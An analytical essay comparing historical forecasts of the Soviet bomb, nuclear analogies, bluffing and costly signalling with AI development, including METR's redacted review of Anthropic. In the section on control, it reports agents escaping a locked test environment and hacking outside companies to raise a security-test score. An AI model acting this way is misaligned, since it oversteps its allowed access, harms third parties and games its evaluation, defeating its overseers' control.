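Most forecasters who predicted when the Soviets would have the bomb did not say what they meant by having it. It could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a device, or owning a stockpile and aircraft that could reach American cities, and these achievements can be years apart. In 1946, for example, the CIA expected the Soviets to begin production between 1950 and 1953 and to have a stockpile by 1956.

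Groves's three estimates differ because he was answering a different question each time. In September he assumed that the Soviets would be well organized and have German help. In October he was describing any great power that started with no particular ideas, and in November a country working in complete secrecy. Even the September estimate is ambiguous. He allowed three years for the science and five for the industry, given a major effort. The Soviets would have a bomb in 1950 if they did both at once, or in 1953 if they did one after the other.

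This vagueness also helped forecasters defend themselves. A few weeks after the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", because the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the agency's earliest possible date. Measured from its most probable date, the error was nearly four years. The historian Houghton blurs this distinction by describing 1953 as the consensus for the "earliest probable date".

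Gordin also found that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, by which time it meant 1954. Forecasters who postpone their date by a year every year are not learning from the progress made in the meantime.

He sees the same habit in the CIA's 1948 estimate, because mid-1950 was five years after the first bombs and mid-1953 was five years after the estimate. But Steury's documents show that the CIA had already given the range 1950 to 1953 in October 1946, when 1953 was about seven years away. The CIA's mistake was closer to the opposite, since it kept the same range of dates while the evidence changed.

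By 1948 many of the estimates agreed. Compton's earliest date was 1952, the journalist William Laurence also said 1952, and the CIA said 1953. Such agreement is reassuring only if the forecasters' errors are independent. If each forecaster's typical error is s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n forecasts has a typical error of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each forecaster's typical error (s) is three years, averaging ten forecasts with uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0) would reduce it to about 11 months. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of ten would still typically be off by 2.2 years, and the average of a thousand by 2.1. The CIA and the British committee both relied heavily on the supposed shortage of uranium, so asking the second added little. The calculation also assumes that everyone is forecasting the same event. Two people who both say "five years"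 disagree if one means a test and the other means a stockpile.

### Did knowing more secrets make forecasts worse?

Gordin concludes that people with more access to secret information tended to give later dates and to be further from the truth. Groves, who had the most access, fits this pattern well. But the sample is small, and some cases don't fit. Bethe, a Los Alamos insider, was only about two years off. In 1948 Compton, also an insider, gave the same earliest date as Laurence, who had seen much less. Vandenberg's first guess missed by about as much as Szilard's, but in the other direction, and within six months he had changed his estimate to five years.

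Gordin does not think the American physicists understood the Soviet program better than Groves did. Uranium, heavy industry and civilian needs were the real constraints on it, and Soviet physicists had started working out the physics in the middle of the war. The American physicists came closer to the right date because they gave less weight to obstacles that Stalin then overcame by force. They were partly lucky, because they had not foreseen that he would do so.

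Whether secret information concerned the rival seems to have mattered more than how much of it a forecaster had. Groves knew better than anyone how hard it had been for Americans to build a bomb, but that knowledge revealed little about what Soviet engineers could do. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. Bethe and Seitz also listed what a country would need to build a bomb, including incentives, scientific talent, technology and uranium, and applied the list to the Soviet Union and several other countries.

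The Americans did much better in 1964, when they announced China's first test a few weeks before it happened. By then they had satellite photographs of the test site.

### What Anthropic showed METR and what it withheld

In AI, companies hold most of the secrets. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) point out that most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from the companies. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, which found progress about twice as fast as before, gave outsiders an unusual chance to look at internal evidence.

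Anthropic showed METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from each stage of training, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the staff did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions.

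Anthropic could also remove any nonpublic information before METR published. It cut most of the key evidence and the analysis of what might stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the cuts and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

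Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what kinds of evidence support them, but not the evidence itself. This matters more because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. METR writes that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what sped up its research could help competitors speed up theirs. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped a rival or worried an investor.

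On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on AI research and development at the company. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. The worry about helping competitors is much weaker for a confidential copy, though a committee can leak it.

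An earlier Anthropic document shows that a summary can be true and still omit important information. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described AI's acceleration of its research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. From the public description alone, a reader could not have told whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, which METR calculated from one of the company's indicators.

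### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company has. Large data centers show up in satellite photographs, and they need building permits and grid connections. An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a company has can estimate the largest model it could train:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

A hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the site needs 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But the same chips can train a model, run experiments or serve customers, and outsiders can't tell these uses apart from power demand alone. If only a quarter of the chips were training the model, an estimate that counted all of them would overstate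 the computation used for training by a factor of four.

Chips appeal to analysts today, as uranium did in 1947, because they are scarce and can be counted. But counting them does not show how well a company uses them. Computing power does not seem to explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a foreign government that watched only the company's chips and power supply would have missed it.

Outsiders can also test any model that a company releases. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so researchers abroad can run the models on their own machines. But outsiders cannot see how much better the unreleased models are. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

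Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic had in August 2026. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialized it for internal work. If so, even a rival that knew its general score would have underestimated its value to the company.

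Unreleased models also affect the apparent trend. Mowshowitz writes that, based only on the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models made that argument hard to defend.

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it can distort comparisons between countries as well. If both sides eventually release models of the same ability, then

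true lead = lead in released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose American releases are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American company holds its models back for five months and the Chinese company for one, the true American lead is ten months. If the American company waits one month and the Chinese company eight, China is a month ahead. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so they can misjudge both who is leading and by how much. States trying to deter each other's projects would have the same difficulty.

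Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. Companies could publish such dates, along with test scores, after a delay of a few months and without explaining how they built the models. This would at least stop outsiders from treating a release date as the date when a company first had the capability. But CSET warns that experts start from such different assumptions about how AI research works that new data may not lead them to agree.

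## How far the atomic bomb and other analogies carry over to AI

Nobody has seen superintelligence, and outsiders see little of what AI companies are developing, so people often reason from an older technology whose history they know. Someone arguing by analogy lists features that a known case and an unknown case share, then infers that the unknown case also has some further feature of the known one. For example, one might argue that because eminent scientists ridiculed atomic energy and the bomb worked, superintelligence, which some scientists now ridicule, will work too.

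Such an argument is good only if the shared features cause the inferred one. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article on legal reasoning, points out that a green hat resembles a green truck in color but differs in many other ways. Their shared color is no reason to estimate the hat's weight from the truck's. Ridicule is a similarly poor sign that an idea will succeed, since scientists have also ridiculed many ideas that failed. Ord concludes more modestly from the same history that a prominent expert's dismissal of a technology is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

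Physicists in the 1940s used analogies too, with mixed results. They suspected that plutonium-239 would split as uranium-235 does, and experiments proved them right. Both nuclei have an odd number of neutrons, which makes them easy to split when they absorb one more. The Americans also hoped that the gun design for the uranium bomb would work with plutonium. It would not, because reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which starts the chain reaction too early unless the pieces come together faster than a gun can drive them.

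### How accurate analogies are

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how analogies influenced the American decision to fight in Vietnam. He argued that leaders use analogies to think through a decision as well as to justify it afterward. While deciding whether to intervene on a large scale, President Lyndon Johnson wrote in a note to himself, "To give in = another Munich." At Munich in 1938, Britain had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed anyway. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly warned Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich.

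As Khong explained in *Beware of Munich* (2021), an analogy like Munich supplies several answers at once. Johnson took from it that the stakes were enormous, that giving in would be wrong, and that force would work. The last answer depends on whether Hitler would have backed down if Britain had stood firm, which nobody knows.

Khong reports that analogies have generally led policymakers astray, because the similarities hide important differences. But scholars tend to study wars and crises, and an analogy that helped a leader avoid a war may leave little trace. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. If Johnson had made up his mind before he thought of Munich, a better analogy would not have changed it.

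Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers can count every forecast. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. The experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts who used unaided judgment. Accuracy rose to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

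The earlier thesis by Green (2003), *Forecasting Decisons in Conflicts*, compared four methods on eight conflicts.

| Method | Who used it | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | Experts on conflict | 96 | About a third |
| Game theory | 21 game theorists | 98 | About a third |
| Structured analogies | Experts on conflict | 60 | 45% |
| Acting out the conflict | 492 participants, with students playing the roles | 105 | 62% |

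The advantage of structured analogies over unaided judgment is promising but uncertain. With 60 forecasts in one group and 96 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, even if the forecasts were independent. Forecasters' confidence did not help identify the good forecasts. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and low-confidence ones 41 percent.

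These experiments were about how people behave in conflicts, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of technology, but they suggest that a single, casually chosen analogy deserves little trust. The most accurate forecasters in the experiments had direct experience of their closest analogy. Almost everyone who now compares AI with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, knows the project only from books and films.

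### The bomb and AI, feature by feature

Psychologists have found that superficial resemblances strongly influence which past case comes to mind, but that people judge an analogy mainly by its deeper structure once they can see both cases. This is a good reason to write the features down. The last column of the table shows how each difference affects claims about superintelligence, compared with similar claims about the bomb.

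| Feature | Bomb before July 1945 | AI in December 2026 | Effect on claims about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled theory | Physicists could calculate the critical mass and energy from measurable constants | No theory predicts exactly what a better model will be able to do | Weakens feasibility and timing claims |
| Definite test of success | One explosion | No agreed test | Weakens timing and possession claims, which become hard to check |
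| Intermediate products | A reactor from December 1942, but no miniature bomb | Models that write software and prove theorems | Strengthens feasibility and timing claims |
| Weapon or general-purpose tool | Weapon | Tool with many uses, some of them military | Strengthens claims of broad economic effects, weakens claims of a decisive military effect |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly companies | Strengthens timing claims, because work can proceed without a government decision; weakens claims that a particular state will possess it |
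| Visible infrastructure | Secret plants | Data centers that satellites can photograph | Strengthens possession claims about who is trying, but says little about who is ahead |
| Control of the result | A bomb does nothing until someone sets it off | AI agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes | Weakens claims about the power it will give its owner |

AI researchers have products but no settled theory, so their evidence is strongest for systems slightly better than today's and gets weaker for much more advanced ones.

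The bomb's history also shows that the size of a technological advance can depend on how it is measured. Ord notes that plutonium releases about three million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. But one more Nagasaki-type bomb probably cost more than enough TNT to release the same energy. The bomb was therefore a sudden jump in energy per kilogram, but probably not in energy per dollar. Similarly, an AI system could be far more capable than people but cost too much to replace most of them.

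The difference in control matters most to the claim that whoever builds superintelligence will dominate the world. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The owner of an atomic bomb did not have to worry that it would act on its own. A state might therefore build superintelligence first without gaining the power the bomb analogy implies.

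### What Ord takes from the bomb

Ord studied the bomb partly to learn about AI, but he treats the bomb's history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map. In 2022 he listed several differences between the two cases: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies or open academic groups might develop them instead of governments. The distinction between AI and weapons has since become less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

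Ord draws one of his lessons from leaks of atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, which got key ideas between roughly two months and two years after the Americans or British had them. He infers that an AI developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos would still have rivals close behind, and so could not count on building powerful AI first and using its lead to make that AI safe. The main objection, which Ord accepts in part, is that unusually many people volunteered to leak secrets to the Soviets, because many Western scientists and students sympathized with communism. He replies that other beliefs, such as a commitment to open technology, could motivate leakers now.

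Ord also draws a lesson about the word "conservative". In 1939 Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord sees the same confusion in discussions of AI, where engineers conservatively assume slow progress and safety researchers conservatively assume fast progress. This comparison carries over well because the confusion has the same cause in both cases. When a possibility is uncertain and the stakes are high, caution about what to believe and caution about what to do can call for opposite assumptions.

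### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project. The argument is that a huge government effort produced the bomb in three years and could do the same for AGI.

A huge effort sped up the American bomb program so much in 1942 because the program had until then lacked money and priority. AI companies are already well funded. Axios calls their data center construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, whereas the entire bomb program cost about 0.75 percent of one year's American GDP, or nine days of wartime spending. More government money would therefore probably speed up AI much less than it sped up the bomb.

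Supporters could answer that, besides providing money, a government could approve power plants quickly, tighten security, and bring competing companies' researchers and chips together. The bomb's history gives this some support, since Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have finished the bomb during the war without British help. But the scientists Britain sent to Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb.

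The comparison also relies on the one program that succeeded, though a national project does not guarantee success. All five major powers in the war tried to develop atomic weapons, and only the American program, with British help, produced one before the war ended. Germany had enough industry to attempt it, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a different objection, that China would notice an American project of this size and might sabotage it.

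### Copying the Trinity calculation

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI safety campaigner, wants AI companies to assess the danger of their technology, as physicists did when they calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had made such a calculation and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He proposes that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the Trinity test after calculations put the odds of disaster at slightly below three in a million.

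Compton's number is doubtful. Singham's *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* calls some details of the interview apocryphal. A reader's comment on the review quotes Hans Bethe as saying that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. The physicists compared energy gains with energy losses. They did not estimate a small chance of ignition and accept it.

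Another of Singham's readers asks what an AI calculation would be based on. Tegmark and his students have some data from games, where they tested how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones and extrapolated to larger gaps in ability. But this extrapolation is much less secure than setting an upper limit on a reaction. Each new AI system would also need its own estimate, because the chance of losing control depends on how developers train and supervise the system, whereas the properties of nitrogen are fixed.

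Tegmark's proposal is more convincing as a procedure than as a source of exact numbers. A company that had to publish its estimate would also have to publish its assumptions, which outsiders could then attack. Ord thinks the original check fell short here because secrecy prevented any outside review and the physicists wanted the bomb to work. He would have had one team argue against the test and another repeat the analysis independently. AI companies could adopt both measures even without a theory as good as nuclear physics.

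### The dispute over *Pacing the Frontier*

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Several signatories compared AI with nuclear technology in comments copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

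Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, feared that competition with China would lead developers to take terrible risks. He cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, writing that its scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but "chose to run a test detonation anyways". A critic replied that Zhao had the history wrong, because the worry was about nitrogen and the physicists had satisfied themselves before the test that ignition would not happen.

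The critic is right about the precedent, which may even count against Zhao. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If his memory was accurate, at least one leader of the project put safety ahead of winning during a real war.

But Zhao's conclusion does not depend on this example, and the Manhattan Project offers a better one. By mid-1943 some of its leading scientists feared that Germany had been running a reactor for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material. They started theoretical work on radioactive poisons of their own and chose the most suitable isotopes. Germany had no working reactor, and the Americans dropped the work after deciding that such an attack was unlikely. But fear of a rival had already led them to start on a weapon they might not otherwise have pursued.

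Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, compared AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Here the two cases share a mechanism, since each step in the process causes the next. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another that is r times as large. If r is below 1, the improvements add up to a limited total:

total improvement = first round × 1/(1 − r)

Let r be the size of each round of AI progress relative to the one before. If r is 0.8, the rounds shrink and total progress levels off at five times the first round. If r is 1.1, the rounds keep growing, and the twentieth is about six times as large as the first. Physicists in 1939 could investigate the corresponding number for a nuclear chain reaction by counting the neutrons released by each fission. Nobody has measured r for AI with similar precision, and it could fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries or run short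 of computing power. The comparison with a chain reaction helps identify r as the quantity to measure, but it does not show that r is above 1.

The signatories could support the statement without a nuclear analogy. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. People also use nuclear history to support opposite policies. Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AGI use it to argue for racing, while Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* uses Oppenheimer's later views to argue for international control.

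### Electricity and fusion power

The history of electricity suggests that AI's economic effects will arrive slowly even if the technology works well. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors provided only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The largest gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

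Companies adopting AI may have to reorganize before they benefit much, as companies adopting electricity did, so a similar delay is plausible. But AI reaches customers through computers and networks they already have, whereas electricity needed new wiring. A sufficiently capable AI could also help plan the reorganization, which electric motors could not. The comparison is relevant to how quickly AI will change the economy, but it provides little evidence about when superintelligence will arrive or what it could do in a war.

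As an analogy for AI, fusion power suggests repeated delay. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it, but powering the lasers took about a hundred times as much energy as the target released. Physicists had understood the basic reactions since the 1930s, and hydrogen bombs had shown that people could set them off, but this good evidence of feasibility did not give physicists a reliable date for fusion power.

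AI's early history looks similar to fusion's, with decades of predictions that human-level machines were about twenty years away. The main difference is that AI developers now sell what they have built so far, which pays for more research and gives them constant feedback from users, while fusion researchers have had no comparable product. That makes another seventy-year delay less likely for AI, although progress could still stall short of superintelligence.

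The choice among these analogies can largely determine a forecast. Suppose an official estimates the chance that AI will transform the world within ten years, taking 90 percent from the bomb, 20 percent from electricity and 5 percent from fusion. Equal weights give a forecast of 38 percent. Giving the bomb 80 percent of the weight and the others 10 percent each raises the forecast to about 75 percent, while giving the bomb 10 percent and the others 45 percent each lowers it to 20 percent. The official has learned nothing new about AI, yet a precaution that costs half of the loss it would prevent is worth taking only under the 75 percent forecast.

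Green and Armstrong's method guards against this by having experts rate the similarities while someone else works out the forecast. It would work less well for AI, because every expert already knows what happened with the bomb, electricity and fusion, and can guess which forecast a high rating will produce.

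## Bluffing, hiding and showing

A government or company with a secret technology knows more about it than any outside forecaster, but may have reasons to mislead people. A state can gain by pretending to have a weapon it lacks or by hiding one it has. Outsiders learn something from a claim to have a technology only if a bluffer would have been less likely to make that claim than someone who has the technology.

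### When a claim informs anyone

A costly signal is an act that informs because someone bluffing would find it too expensive. Suppose that being believed is worth the same amount, B, to a real developer and to a bluffer. A signal separates them only if

cost to a real developer < B < cost to a bluffer

Suppose sending a signal brings a benefit, B, of 10 and costs a real developer 4 and a bluffer 15. The real developer would gain 6 by sending it and the bluffer would lose 5, so only the real developer sends it and observers can trust it. If a crisis raises B to 20, the bluffer would gain 5 and sends it too, so observers can no longer tell the two apart. If B falls to 3, neither sends it.

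Talking costs almost nothing, so a bare announcement usually fails this test. It can pass if the bluffer is likely to be caught and will suffer for it:

cost to a bluffer = cost of making the claim + chance of exposure × penalty

Suppose a bluffer gains 10 from a false claim, loses 1 by making it, and loses another 50 if exposed. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the average loss is 6, so bluffing is worthwhile. With a 30 percent chance, the average loss is 16, and the bluffer does better to keep quiet. Satellites and auditors therefore help honest speakers by increasing the average loss from lying.

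### Four claims that outran reality

On November 6, 1947, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said in a speech that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". The first Soviet test was still 21 months away. In 1948 Andrey Vyshinsky, who later succeeded Molotov, called the American monopoly an illusion. The Soviet Union could drop such hints whether or not it had a bomb, because no foreigner could inspect its laboratories. The CIA kept to its forecast that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953.

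Gordin explains that the Soviets hinted at a bomb before they had one, to deter an American attack, and kept quiet after testing one, so as not to provoke an attack before they had a stockpile. In September 1949 the Americans detected radioactive debris, which revealed the true date of the test. Even then, the Soviet news agency suggested that the blast might have been construction work and maintained that the country had had the secret of the bomb since 1947.

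Nikita Khrushchev's missile boasts worked much better. The Soviets had already made rocket threats during the Suez crisis of 1956, though they had no rocket in service that could reach England. In an account released by the Department of Defense, an American analyst recalls a British intelligence officer saying that two of the four bomber squadrons on Cyprus and Crete went home because of the threat. The story is second-hand, but it suggests why Khrushchev might have thought bluffing worthwhile.

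In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Sputnik was an excellent signal because only a country with a powerful rocket could put anything into orbit. But it did not show how many missiles the Soviets had. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and many Americans believed him because the claim about the rocket had proved true.

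The table compares American estimates with the number of ICBMs the Soviets had deployed. The figures for 1960 come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the estimates for 1961 from Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected | Soviet ICBMs deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
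| CIA, late 1957 | 100 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 at the end of 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| National estimate before September 1961 | 140 to 200 in mid-1961 | About 4 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 4 |

The supposed "missile gap" suited the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who used it in the 1960 presidential campaign. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day judges Kennedy fairly leniently, because it took until late 1961 for a satellite to show that no missiles were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia. That October, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union.

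By then the United States had 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 4, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The United States went on to build about a thousand. Fear of the gap helped to start this expansion but cannot fully explain it, since most of the missiles came after the bluff had collapsed. The bluff gave Khrushchev about four years of inflated prestige, but it also helped to create a much better-armed opponent.

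Juan Perón, by contrast, probably believed what he said. On March 24, 1951, the Argentine president announced that his country had achieved controlled nuclear fusion on an island in a Patagonian lake. He relied on Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist for whom he had built an expensive laboratory there. Most physicists abroad dismissed the news. Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, doubted it too, but it led him to think about how to hold a gas hot enough to fuse. He came up with a magnetic container called the stellarator, and within months the US Atomic Energy Commission gave Princeton $50,000 to study it. In 1952 Argentine scientists inspected Richter's laboratory and found no sign of fusion, and Perón's government closed it.

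Perón's spending was good evidence that he trusted Richter, but it gave outsiders no reason to do the same, because a costly signal shows what the sender believes, and the sender can be wrong.

The Strategic Defense Initiative mixed sincere hope with deception. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the United States began research on lasers and other weapons to shoot them down. Reagan seems to have believed in the goal. Soviet scientists soon advised that their country could defeat such a system for much less than it would cost to build. Mikhail Gorbachev still took it seriously enough to refuse deep cuts in nuclear weapons at the 1986 Reykjavik summit unless the Americans kept their research in the laboratory. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of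 research to learn whether beam weapons could stop missiles. The United States had spent roughly $30 billion on the program by 1993 and never deployed the system.

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses as a case study the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four interceptor tests in 1983 and 1984. In 1994 congressional auditors reported that the Army had planned to deceive Soviet observers by blowing up the target if the interceptor merely passed close to it, so that the miss would look like a hit. The interceptor missed by too much in the first two tests for the trick to work, and the Army had dropped the plan by the fourth, in which the interceptor did hit. If the trick had worked, the Soviets would have seen what looked like a successful demonstration, even though it did not require a working weapon.

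### Whether to hide or reveal

A technology's owner can lose the secret by showing it, in addition to what it spends on the display. In the first example, the real developer spent 4 to gain a benefit of 10. If the display also helps an enemy find a countermeasure, at a further loss of 8, the total loss of 12 exceeds the benefit and the developer does better to stay silent. A state's silence is therefore poor evidence that it has nothing to show.

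Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe why it is hard to deter an enemy with a weapon that works only while the enemy does not understand it. A state can hide such a weapon and deter nobody, claim to have it and meet with disbelief, or demonstrate it and help the enemy defeat it. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks them, but fail to deter an attack because they have not told anyone about it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After spies revealed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to regain some of the tracking ability they had lost.

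Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask whether it has other ways of doing the same thing and how easily the enemy could respond. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly had a program for disrupting Soviet military communications. It was irreplaceable and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness cheaply, so hiding it was an easy choice. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways of listening, and changing the radio procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they have substitutes for it and the enemy would find it hard to respond.

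A state can sometimes avoid choosing between showing a weapon and hiding it by revealing what the weapon does but not how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, releasing enough accurate information to worry the Soviets while misleading their engineers with false details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. This suggests the approach may have worked, but the Soviets might have failed to find a countermeasure anyway. Mahnken describes a more aggressive use of partial disclosure, in which a state tries to make its rivals waste money defending against something they only partly understand.

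Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that hiding a weapon can also make it less effective in combat, because crews who cannot practice with it in realistic conditions may use it badly. He also warns that appearances can mislead even when nobody is lying. Soviet warships of the Cold War looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while better American ships looked weak because they kept their missiles inside the hull.

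### The demonstration debate of 1945

Stealth aircraft and submarine tracking lose value when an enemy learns to counter them. With the atomic bomb, the United States worried instead that revealing it would lead other countries to copy it. Ord argues that one of the most important atomic secrets was that a bomb was feasible. A government whose bomb program fails loses everything it spent, so doubt about feasibility discourages spending. Suppose a program costs 5 and a bomb is worth 10. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of success expects to get back only 3, so it doesn't start a program. Once another country has exploded a bomb, the chance is close to 100 percent and the program is worth its cost.

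In June 1945, a month before the Trinity test, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago raised this point in a memorandum to the government, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They are best known for proposing that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island to representatives of the United Nations, which then meant the countries allied against the Axis. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries accepted international control. The scientists feared that a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on such control.

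Franck and colleagues had a second argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. They argued that an arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration, so if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay any demonstration and build up its lead. Other countries would then have to decide whether to invest "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'". The two arguments support opposite policies on a demonstration, but both count against bombing Japan. They also expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, an estimate more accurate than nearly all the later official ones.

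Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked a panel of four senior physicists for advice. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. But they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They also said that scientists had no special competence in the political questions. According to OSTI, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, agreed with them on June 21.

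In *The Decision To Use The Atomic Bomb* (1947), Stimson explained why the United States did not demonstrate the bomb before using it. The New Mexico test could not prove that any particular bomb would explode when dropped from an airplane, because the mechanism for setting it off at the right height needed its own trial. A failed demonstration would have been worse than none, because it would have made a real threat look like a bluff. The United States also had no bombs to spare.

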